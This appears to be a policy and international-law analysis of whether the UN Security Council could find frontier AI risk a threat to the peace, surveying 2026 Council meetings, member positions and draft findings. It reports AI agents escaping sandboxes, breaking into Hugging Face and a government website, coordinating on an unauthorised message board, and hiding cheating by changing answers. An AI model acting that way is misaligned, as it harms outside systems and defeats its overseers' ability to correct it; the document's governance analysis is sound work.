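On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term on the Council, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with Denmark, France and Greece. The four states recalled the Council's "primary responsibility" under the UN Charter and promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". They stressed that states must use AI in accordance with international law.

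The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, sees the statement as a way for interested members to follow AI's security effects without arguing about who should govern the technology. That describes its purpose fairly, but the statement is not binding, and only four of the Council's fifteen members joined it. France will be the last of the four still on the Council after Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026.

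At the informal dialogue of 2 September 2026, members discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. This subject was less controversial, since even governments that oppose rules for AI may welcome a tool that gives peacekeepers earlier warning of an attack.

### The incidents of 2026

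Three weeks later, members discussed AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human guidance. Companies test agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be sealed off from the outside world, but agents reached it several times in 2026.

In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

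OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public information, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

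Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged their behaviour misaligned (contrary to what their developers intended) because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these four cases.

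These incidents are strong evidence that companies cannot yet rely on their sandboxes. They also show that a failed test can harm outsiders, including a foreign government. The length of the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing or slow to stop them.

They are much weaker evidence of loss of control in the full sense, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The published accounts do not describe an agent that kept running after its developer tried to shut it down. Human error also contributed, at least in Anthropic's cases. A model that hits a real target by mistake while practising cyberattacks is less alarming than one that starts hacking during office work. But Bengio told the Council that, that summer, agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. If agents become good at hiding what they do, developers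 may not know there is anything to correct.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and convened the meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Bengio spoke first, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face followed.

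Bengio was the harshest critic of the companies. He told members that the builders of the most powerful systems "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He acknowledged that some people suspect the companies' warnings are marketing, but said that the agents' behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had confirmed it. He also rejected the companies' excuse that competition leaves them no choice, saying that they had said they would slow down if they could, and that they can.

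He identified three dangers: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc. An earlier version of the Reuters story quotes him as telling the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", but a speaker's use of the word "threat" has no legal effect.

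Altman argued that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He called for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and dangers, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. He told members that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". OpenAI presumably believed in July that its sandboxes were good enough, so requiring strong evidence would be a serious restraint if someone other than the developer judged that evidence.

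Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He was most concerned about misuse, such as the development of biological weapons, and about AI improving faster than its developers could control it. He proposed three kinds of cooperation:

- Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- Systems that let states assess frontier models and check that others are keeping their commitments.
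- Common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter for global security.

The first proposal would add little to existing law, because resolution 1540 already requires every state to ban private groups from making biological weapons by any means, which would include AI. The second would be new and much harder to achieve, because governments and companies would have to let outsiders examine some of their most valuable secrets.

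Delangue, whose company had been attacked in July, drew a different lesson from the incident. He warned that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI, and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what their agents did. He also cautioned members against science-fiction imagery and decisions based on fear.

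Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself, and it chose a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders, which makes safety rules harder to draft. But wider access would help attackers too, and the company's experience does not show which side would gain more.

All four speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. None of their main requests would require the Council's enforcement powers, because governments could agree to share reports or adopt testing standards without the Council. The United States and China have made their own narrow deal on AI incidents. A law-making resolution could require every state to report incidents, but any permanent member could veto it.

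### What the permanent members want

The United States has changed its position more than any other permanent member. In July 2023 its delegate proposed working with governments, companies and civil society on responsible AI, and in 2024 Blinken spoke of setting rules and mobilising a collective response. Kratsios was milder on 23 September 2026 than he had been the year before, but he did not change the policy. He accepted international dialogue on AI, provided that it did not "drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report of the meeting, says he also argued that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause.

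The American government therefore opposed the kind of international rules that the heads of two leading American AI companies had just asked for. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, attributes the policy mainly to competition with China. The Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American technology and standards, and it regards international bodies as an obstacle to innovation and open to Chinese influence.

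**China** wants the UN to have a central role. In December 2024 its delegate said the UN should become "the main channel for global AI governance". In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, an executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, called for international consensus on rules and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", evidently a reference to American limits on chip exports. A year later Ambassador Fu Cong warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

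China's support for the UN does not necessarily extend to Security Council action. China has complained that AI governance could become a game for wealthy countries, which is an argument for the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. A Council measure that slowed AI development might also hurt Chinese companies. China's ambassador said in July 2023 that it wanted leading technology firms to avoid developing risky technology, so China might accept some limits. But it has not committed in these meetings to letting the Council impose them.

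Russia has objected to the Council's involvement in AI from the start. In July 2023 Dmitry Polyanskiy, its deputy ambassador, called it counterproductive to duplicate the General Assembly's work on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the Russian delegate said the Council was "not an appropriate format" for considering AI and accused the United States of trying to impose rules on others while exempting itself.

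On 23 September 2026 Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said each state should decide on the necessary controls itself. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, which would give every participant something close to a veto. Russia objects to regulation by foreigners, but not to regulation as such. In 2023 Polyanskiy had complained that governments lagged behind private developers of digital technology and said the trend "needs to be reversed".

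France has argued most strongly that the Council should take up frontier AI. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the September 2026 meeting and said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged governments to write common rules within the UN and to create a global mechanism for governing AI.

France argued that the Council should be involved because AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. This is a cautious argument, because the Council has treated the spread of biological and chemical weapons as its responsibility since the 1990s. It is a stronger argument for addressing misuse of AI than loss of control over it, which may not involve anyone who wants a weapon.

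Britain convened the first meeting because "AI will affect the work of the Council", as James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, put it. He called for global governance of transformative technologies. In September 2025 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, put more emphasis on resilience. A year later Foreign Secretary Miliband said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and AI companies were transparent, and get better at preventing accidents. He argued that countries would enjoy AI's full benefits only if it was regulated.

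Barrot and Miliband represent permanent members that favour common rules, but neither seems to have publicly proposed a binding Council measure.

### Views among the elected members

Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, gave one of the broadest accounts of the Council's powers at the September 2026 meeting. He argued that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", and that members should not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence. According to The News International, he also warned against both too much regulation and too little. His test would easily cover AI, but also satellites, undersea cables and most of the modern economy. Russia and India feared this kind of expansion of the Council's powers over climate change.

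Earlier elected members had also asked for action. In December 2024 Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a speech urging the Council to acknowledge the new vulnerabilities AI creates and to consider measures to reduce them. Algeria's delegate wanted a binding framework against the misuse of military AI. In September 2025 Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister said the world needed to limit the harm that "a few countries and private companies" could do with so much power.

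African members in particular have raised these concerns and also demanded access. In the same debate, Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. A proposal that only restricted AI would probably disappoint these governments, much as the climate draft disappointed Kenya by leaving out the major emitters.

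Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes some members as cautious about treating AI mainly as a security matter. They preferred that the General Assembly and specialised forums take the lead, partly to avoid duplication. Members were similarly divided in the debates on AIDS and climate change, although on AI the United States objects more to international control than to the choice of forum.

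### No resolution and no finding

As of early December 2026, the Council appears to have adopted no resolution on AI as a subject and made no Article 39 determination about it. Security Council Report's August 2025 list of documents on AI includes no resolution, and none appears in the accounts of later meetings. In *Aware but Unwired*, written after the informal dialogue of 2 September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation calls AI's implications for Article 39 "underdeveloped", which suggests that the Council had not yet made a determination.

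On 11 September 2026, Global Issues reported that Council members were about to adopt a presidential statement for the 25th anniversary of the 2001 terrorist attacks, after tense talks over, among other things, its wording on new technology. The Council has already found international terrorism to be a threat to the peace, and that finding would cover terrorists' use of AI. A statement on such use would not make AI in general a threat to the peace.

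The Center on International Cooperation thinks a separate agenda item or committee for AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than there is now. Nine members could add an agenda item over an American or Russian objection, but it would achieve little if the governments with the most advanced AI refused to cooperate. The Center therefore advises the Council to adapt what it already has, with regular briefings and more attention to AI in its work on particular countries.

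Security Council members have a new informal group of experts on technology and security, which held its first meeting on 18 November 2026, Global Issues reports. Like the informal group on climate change, it can keep members informed but cannot order anyone to do anything.

Six days later the Council held its open debate on conflict resolution and new technology. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks, and eventually a multilateral framework with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told members they had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. Much of his speech covered older concerns, including disinformation and weapons that select targets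 without human control. The week before, about 100 countries meeting in Geneva had failed to start negotiating a treaty on such weapons.

The Center also argues that repeated debates can gradually shape customary international law, the unwritten rules that form when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. This is plausible for the principle of human control over weapons, which many governments have endorsed in the Council, but much less likely for general limits on frontier AI. The United States, the leading developer of AI, rejected global governance of the technology in September of two successive years, and its objection is strong evidence against a shared rule.

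### The General Assembly's panel and dialogue

Most of the UN's work on civilian AI now takes place under the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus on the terms of two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and come from a balanced range of regions. Its job is to give all governments the same evidence, and it presents a report each year to the Global Dialogue. Governments and others meet at the Dialogue annually, alternating between Geneva and New York, to discuss safe AI, the needs of developing countries and how national rules can fit together. The Dialogue does not cover military AI, which governments discuss in separate forums, including an expert group on autonomous weapons that has existed since 2016.

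Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a state or impose a penalty. In principle, the panel could assess risks, the Dialogue could discuss common rules, and the Council could deal with dangers to international peace that call for compulsory measures. Russia's worry about duplication applies mainly to general debates, since no other UN body could take over the Council's enforcement role.

In practice, the Council is only loosely connected to the UN's new AI bodies. The Center on International Cooperation found that the Council had no systematic way of drawing on them. The panel described the Hugging Face incident in a brief on the risks of misaligned agents just as the Assembly opened, and its co-chair, Bengio, addressed the Council that month, but he was there because France had invited him.

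WHO had a clearer role in the Ebola response because it could declare an international emergency and give the Council case numbers. The AI panel has no obvious equivalent of that declaration, and nobody has a simple measure of how close the world is to losing control of an AI system. The agreed definition of an AI incident that Bengio proposed would at least let the panel measure whether incidents were becoming more frequent or more serious.

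Moving the whole subject to the General Assembly would meet Russia's objection to the Council handling it, but not the American objection. The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, a day after Kratsios had told the Council that it rejected global governance of AI.

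## Whether AI catastrophe risk could be found a threat to the peace

Lawyers have written little about whether the Security Council could make an Article 39 determination about AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation lists this among five gaps in the Council's handling of AI. It calls AI's implications for such determinations "underdeveloped" and advises the Council to clarify them. It focuses mainly on AI in conflict, including targeting, disinformation and cyber operations, rather than on a system that nobody can control.

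Others have called for international action in more general terms. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed in light of the warnings from company leaders. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now manage those from AI. Governments could respond to either call with a treaty as easily as with a Council resolution.

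The most useful legal analysis is about computer attacks. In *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, De Souza Dias (2021) asked when a cyber incident could be a threat to the peace. She found that the Council has wide discretion, but that its practice suggests a threat must be linked, at least indirectly, to fighting or to physical damage to people, property or nature. This helps the case for AI, because serious physical harm would be enough even without a war. She calls her views tentative, and she reads precedents broadly, listing HIV as a past threat to the peace although the Council said only that it "may pose a risk".

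Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) adds that lawyers widely read the UN Charter as technology-neutral, since its rules concern effects rather than the means that produce them. It also describes Article 39 determinations as "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal in character". Nothing in the Charter therefore rules out a finding on AI, but supporters of such a finding would need to persuade other members that AI resembles dangers the Council has already accepted as threats to the peace.

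### How AI compares with earlier dangers

The Council's findings from Rhodesia to Haiti mostly involved cross-border effects, existing harm, a link to violence, and someone the Council could tell to act differently.

| | AI catastrophe | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 | Climate change | Weapons proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects across borders | Probably global | Regional | Global | Global | Often global |
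| Existing harm | Computer intrusions, no disaster | Over 2,500 deaths | Over 500,000 deaths | Large and growing | Past use of such weapons |
| Link to violence | Clear for misuse, uncertain for loss of control | Unrest in states recovering from war | Mostly through existing wars | Indirect and disputed | Direct |
| Someone to give orders to | A few companies and their governments | Only governments that closed borders | Warring parties | Every emitter | Governments and smugglers |

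AI's cross-border effects support finding a threat to the peace. A system that escapes its developer could reach computers in any connected country within minutes, far faster than a virus travels. One of the 2026 intrusions affected a foreign government. According to The News International, Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September that this was a danger "none can contain alone". But while a model is still in training, the danger is in one developer's data centre, and harm abroad is only predicted.

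The case for a finding is weakest on existing harm. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents describe unauthorised access to computers, not deaths or wrecked equipment. Ebola and COVID-19, by contrast, had killed many people by the time the Council voted. Proliferation is a more helpful comparison, because the Council adopted resolution 1540 before any terrorist group had a nuclear weapon, although everybody already knew what such a weapon could do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, cites the contrast between today's lack of consensus on AI risk and the unified response to Hiroshima.

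How direct the link to violence is depends on the kind of AI danger. If someone used a model to design a biological weapon, the link would be more direct than it was for Ebola, and the case would overlap with resolution 1540. An accidental loss of control would be closer to climate change, where critics could dispute each step between the cause and any fighting.

AI would be easier for the Council to act on than disease or climate change, mainly because the Council would have fewer parties to address. A virus spreads without anyone directing it, and greenhouse gases come from every country, but frontier AI comes from a small number of companies that need enormous data centres and advanced chips. The Council could tell a government to halt one training run, much as it told Iran to halt enrichment. This advantage could disappear if an AI system escaped its developer's control. Security Council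 Report notes that UN advisers have considered systems that nobody could meaningfully attribute to any person, company or state. The Council would then have to address the governments on whose territory the system was running.

### Three possible findings

Much of what a finding's supporters would have to prove would depend on its wording. No government has proposed the sample sentences below.

A general finding would follow resolution 1540 and apply to a type of danger, wherever it arose:

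An illustrative clause might read, "Affirming that the development of frontier artificial intelligence that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop constitutes a threat to international peace and security".

The Council has made findings this broad on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and de Souza Dias accepts that a general situation can qualify. The main difficulty with a finding on AI would be defining which systems it covers. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had treaties behind them by 2004, and governments broadly agreed on what they were. No treaty defines frontier AI, and the most capable model may be ordinary within a year. The sample avoids this problem by referring to a lack of control instead of a level of capability, but someone would still have to judge whether a system was under control. A developer whose agents sometimes ignored instructions would argue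 that it had control because it could switch them off. The finding would also have no end date and would cover companies in several of the countries voting on it.

A Security Council finding that a specific AI incident threatened the peace would be modelled on the Ebola resolution. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, copies itself onto rented computers in a dozen countries and keeps attacking other systems. Hospitals and power networks fail in three countries, people die, and the developer cannot stop the agent.

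For illustration, a Security Council resolution could include the clause "Determining that the unprecedented extent of the disruption caused by an artificial intelligence system operating outside human control constitutes a threat to international peace and security".

De Souza Dias discusses a fairly close parallel, the 2017 NotPetya attack, which she considers a possible threat to the peace. The malicious program hit Ukraine's main airport and state banks, and shut down automatic sensors at the Chernobyl nuclear site, so staff had to monitor radiation by hand. Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack, but a finding about the AI escape would not need a culprit, just as the Ebola finding did not.

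The intrusions of 2026 would probably not be enough for the Council to find a threat to the peace. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* says that agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" and had acted against instructions. That is good evidence that a worse incident could happen. But most crimes are not threats to the peace, and de Souza Dias thinks it is unclear whether harm confined to data and software can count as one if there is no prospect of physical consequences.

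A refusal finding would deal with a single state. The Iran resolutions are the natural model, although in 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment without expressly finding a threat. Members who wanted firmer legal ground could write:

A hypothetical finding might read, "Determining that State A's failure to comply with the Council's 1 March request to admit inspectors to its artificial intelligence project constitutes a threat to international peace and security".

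Iran had accepted inspections when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. No comparable treaty obliges a state to open its AI projects, so State A would at first have no inspections to refuse. The Council could solve this in the two steps it used with Libya in 1992, when it first urged the government to answer certain requests and later treated its failure to do so as a threat to the peace.

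The Council could warn State A that starting a particular training run without inspection would be a threat to the peace, which would give State A a chance to back down. It warned North Korea in this way in October 2006. After the North Korean government announced that it would conduct a nuclear test, the Council said in a presidential statement that a test "would represent a clear threat to international peace and security" (quoted in Pobjie). North Korea tested three days later, and the Council imposed sanctions the same week.

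Members would still need evidence that State A's project was unusually dangerous. Without inspectors, they would have to rely on data about chip purchases and electricity use, intelligence reports, whistleblowers and perhaps earlier accidents. A government can have ordinary reasons for keeping inspectors out, such as protecting military secrets, so refusing inspection would prove little by itself.

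The incident finding is the easiest to defend in law. It would concern damage that had already happened in several countries, require no prediction about future models, and be narrow enough for a government to support without condemning AI in general. The refusal finding is the next easiest to defend, if the Council had first made a clear request and had some evidence of danger. The general finding would depart furthest from past practice. All three would probably be lawful, given the Council's discretion, and a court seems very unlikely to strike one down.

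The incident finding would also come latest. It might help contain a limited disaster, but it would be useless if the first accident were one that nobody could survive or reverse. The refusal finding is the most useful for prevention because the Council could make it before training finished.

A serious AI incident could also lead quickly to a general finding. In 2001, the Council's finding on the September 11 attacks extended to "any act of international terrorism", and members could add a similar phrase about "any" system operating outside human control. They would probably be much more willing to do so after an incident than they are now, but they would be writing rules for a complicated technology in a hurry.

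### Objections to a finding

Article 39 requires a threat to exist, not the harm itself, so its text gives little support to critics who might object that the harm from AI is only predicted. If the Council had to wait for the harm, the Charter would hardly need to list a threat separately from a breach of the peace. De Souza Dias distinguishes the two by timing, but she adds that a threat "implies imminence", and nobody can show that a loss of control is imminent. Her condition is hard to reconcile with resolution 1540, which was not a response to any particular expected attack. Security Council Report warns that by the time the risks of a new technology are clearly visible, they may be harder to contain.

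In the commentary to its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits an existing threat, with its own aim of "working to prevent a threat from existing at all". A delegate opposed to a finding could quote this as an admission that no threat exists. A fair reply is that the threat in that passage is superintelligence itself, whereas a finding would be about people trying to build it without adequate control. Still, a finding would be more convincing if it identified something happening now, such as a particular project or a series of AI escapes.

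Disagreement about probability is harder to answer. Reuters (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". But Yann LeCun told the Security Council in 2024 that there was no evidence of such a risk from the models of that time. Even Dario Amodei's warning to the Security Council, quoted in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), applied only if AI was "managed poorly".

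A conditional danger can be enough for the Council, which found Ebola a threat to the peace partly because of what might happen "unless contained". At Britain's 2023 AI summit, more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, also acknowledged risks from intentional misuse and unintentional misalignment of AI, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). But a government can acknowledge a risk without thinking it likely, and American policy has since changed.

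Supporters can also reply that a small chance of an enormous loss is serious. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths, hundreds of times as many as the West African Ebola epidemic caused. But the Council has never used such a calculation, and Pobjie reads a threat to the peace as requiring both a higher likelihood and greater damage than the endangerment wording does. The calculation would also justify findings on almost any imaginable disaster that was big enough. Supporters would need evidence that an AI catastrophe is more than imaginable, and the best they have now is the agents' recorded behaviour. The Council does not need a precise probability, since it acted on Iran largely because inspectors could not rule out a weapons programme.

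A third objection is that loss of control has no link to armed conflict. On de Souza Dias's reading it would not need one, since material harm can be enough. A link is also plausible, because a government that believes a rival's AI project threatens its survival may sabotage or bomb the project, and the rival may retaliate. This is close to what the American lawyer Michael Matheson saw in the Council's practice, which was a plausible concern that an internal matter might lead to international conflict.

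By that argument, a government could strengthen the case for a finding by threatening to attack the project, and the Council would then be acting against the state under threat. Members would have to decide whether the project or the threatened attack was the danger to peace. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Council condemned the strike. A finding on an AI project should therefore rest mainly on the danger of the system, with the risk of war as a secondary reason.

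Most frontier AI developers are private companies, but this does not prevent the Council from finding a threat to the peace. The Council has already made findings about terrorists and weapons smugglers, who were also private actors, and acted against them by imposing duties on states. AI companies are easier to locate than smugglers because they have offices, shareholders and government licences, and three of their executives addressed the Council in person in New York in September. There are still good reasons to expect trouble with enforcement. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes bodies like the UN as often ill-suited to the direct participation of private firms, and often strongly opposed to it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation points out that the Council's founders designed it for identifiable actors and attributable conduct.

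Developing AI is also lawful, and some governments actively promote it. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". But an Article 39 determination does not require anyone to have broken the law. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, although Iran claimed a treaty right to do so for peaceful purposes. It also found the Ebola outbreak to be a threat to international peace and security, though people who caught the disease had broken no rule.

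A government may also have some duties already. Security Council Report records that states have agreed to voluntary norms, including one against knowingly letting others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. If a government learned that an AI agent was attacking foreign hospitals from a data centre on its soil and did nothing, it would have a weak case for objecting that AI development is lawful. The norm doesn't help much before an attack, and it wouldn't cover a government that had not been told, because it applies only to what a government knowingly allows.

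The most serious objection is that governments could use a finding as a pretext for force. In September 1998 the Council determined that the situation in Kosovo threatened peace and security in the region, but it did not authorise military action. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia six months later, and several member governments cited the Council's resolutions to justify the campaign. A government planning to strike an AI laboratory would likewise cite a Council finding that the laboratory threatened the peace.

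Careful drafting would reduce this danger. Members could cite Article 41 alone, require a further decision before any other measures, and state that nothing in the resolution authorises force. The Council took roughly this approach to Iran in 2006. Governments still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, so careful drafting can take away an attacker's legal argument without preventing the attack. The risk of a pretext is a reason to avoid a loosely worded general finding, which a government could use against any AI project it disliked. It is a weaker reason to reject a finding about a specific project, because an attacker may act without a finding.

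### What a finding would change

A determination would avoid the problems with applying Article 51, because the Council would not have to show an armed attack, prove that anyone intended harm, or attribute the system's conduct to a state. By contrast, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre, a cyber operation may count as an illegal use of force if it is attributable to a state and has an impact similar to conventional force. A private company's accident would usually not meet the first condition, and a model still in training would meet neither.

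The Council could declare an escaped AI system a threat to the peace without knowing who built it, and could order states to take useful steps such as disconnecting infected servers. But it would have to identify the builders before it could punish them, for example by freezing their assets.

The finding would allow the Council to adopt binding measures, but it would not impose any by itself. It also would not establish who was at fault, how likely a catastrophe was, or which measures would work. The Council might agree that a project was a threat and then fail to agree on what to do about it.

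The finding would not authorise anyone to use force, because an Article 39 determination is neither self-defence nor a Chapter VII authorisation. A state that bombed a data centre after the vote and claimed self-defence would still need to prove an armed attack. Its claim might even be weaker if the Council had also imposed effective measures, because Article 51 preserves self-defence only "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security".

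Pobjie cites an argument by the international lawyer Federica Paddeu that would further weaken the attacker's legal position. Article 2(4) of the Charter also forbids force that is inconsistent with the UN's purposes, one of which is to maintain international peace and security. Paddeu reasons that if "international peace and security" covers more kinds of danger, the ban on force also widens. On this view, extending the Council's responsibilities to AI would not loosen the rules on force for individual states.

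The Council could separately authorise force under Article 42, which refers to action "by air, sea, or land forces". Security Council Report notes an argument that, in light of the article's purpose, these words could also cover forcible action by cyber means. That reading could be important for a runaway AI system, because an authorised cyber operation to shut down particular servers might stop the system with fewer deaths than an air strike, although it could also spread to unrelated computers.

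Among measures short of force, Article 41 of the Charter allows the Council to interrupt postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication". Some lawyers read this as covering digital networks. On that reading, the Council could order states to cut off a dangerous data centre from the internet. The order would bind even a state that had never agreed to AI controls, because nearly every government has already promised under the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes denying states outside the agreement any AI chips and manufacturing capability that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, but those states would have no treaty duty to cooperate.

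### A lower entry point

Members who would not call AI a threat to the peace might accept the endangerment wording that they used for COVID-19:

> *Illustration:* "Considering that the development of artificial intelligence beyond reliable human control is likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security"

Pobjie expects less political resistance to wording that stops short of finding a threat to the peace. She gives the example of Francoist Spain in the 1940s, when the Council discussed whether Spain endangered international peace but was reluctant to find a threat to the peace, probably because members were wary of having to impose coercive measures. She also argues that lawyers should read "international peace and security" in the light of new dangers, including those from technological advances the Charter's drafters could not foresee.

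With this wording, the Council could ask for regular reports from the UN's scientific panel on AI, urge governments to share information about incidents, and recommend common safety tests. If the argument from Article 24(1) is right, it could make some of these duties binding, so long as it did not use coercion. Incident reporting would be a sensible first choice, because all four outside speakers at the September 2026 briefing wanted more of it and it would not require any company to stop work.

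But the Article 24(1) argument is still a weak basis for binding duties, because its best authority, the Namibia opinion, concerned an illegal occupation rather than a technology that governments are free to develop.

The Council would have to ask a government for something before it could find that the government's refusal was a threat to the peace. Even a non-binding request under the weaker wording could meet that requirement. The case would be stronger if the government had ignored several reasonable requests for information.

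The Council could also investigate under Article 34, which covers any "situation which might lead to international friction". De Souza Dias thinks a general problem such as ransomware is too broad to count as a situation, but that a single incident or a series of them would certainly qualify. By the same reasoning, the Council could not investigate AI in general but could investigate the 2026 intrusions, at least those that affected other countries. An inquiry could establish how the agents escaped, how long their developers took to notice, and whether any government had been warned. Those facts would be useful in a later debate about whether AI threatened the peace.

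It is less certain that the political threshold is much lower. According to Security Council Report, efforts to follow up the Council's 2024 statement on science with analytical reports from the Secretary-General failed. Russia vetoed the 2021 climate draft even though it called climate change only a "key risk", which is weaker than the endangerment wording.

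## Votes, delay and the options when the Council is blocked

A draft resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against it, however it was worded. How hard it would be to pass depends mostly on where the dangerous project is.

### Counting the votes

The first case is a project in a country that has no veto, where no permanent member would use one on its behalf. The sponsors then need nine of the Council's fifteen votes. If all five permanent members vote in favour, the sponsors need four of the ten elected members. If China and Russia abstain, they need six. Abstentions do not block a resolution, so nine elected members could in theory pass one while all five permanent members abstained. Any seven members can also defeat a text by not voting for it. In December 2014 a draft on Palestinian statehood got only eight votes in favour, so it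 would have failed even if the United States had not voted against it.

In March 2011 no permanent member was willing to veto action against Libya. The Council adopted resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians there, with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, including those of China and Russia. NATO's campaign ended with the fall of the Libyan government. China and Russia complained that NATO had gone far beyond the mandate, and that October they vetoed a much milder draft resolution on Syria. The Council can therefore use its full range of powers against a government that no permanent member will protect, but members take into account how the last authorisation turned out.

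Few large AI projects would lack an ally with a veto. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. That leaves about a tenth for everyone else, including Britain and France, which also have vetoes. Some of the remainder presumably serves American or Chinese companies, and the United States might protect an American firm's data centre in the Gulf almost as readily as one in Texas.

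However, a permanent member can stop protecting an ally. China, North Korea's ally, voted for a series of sanctions on the country between 2006 and 2017 before vetoing a new round in 2022. A government could quickly lose its protector's support if its AI project frightened that protector.

If the project is in China or the United States, that country can defeat the draft with its own veto. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that American support for rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful, and Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the draft, and it vetoed another such draft three months later. Since the United States vetoed a request to obey a court, it would certainly veto an order to shut down one of its leading companies.

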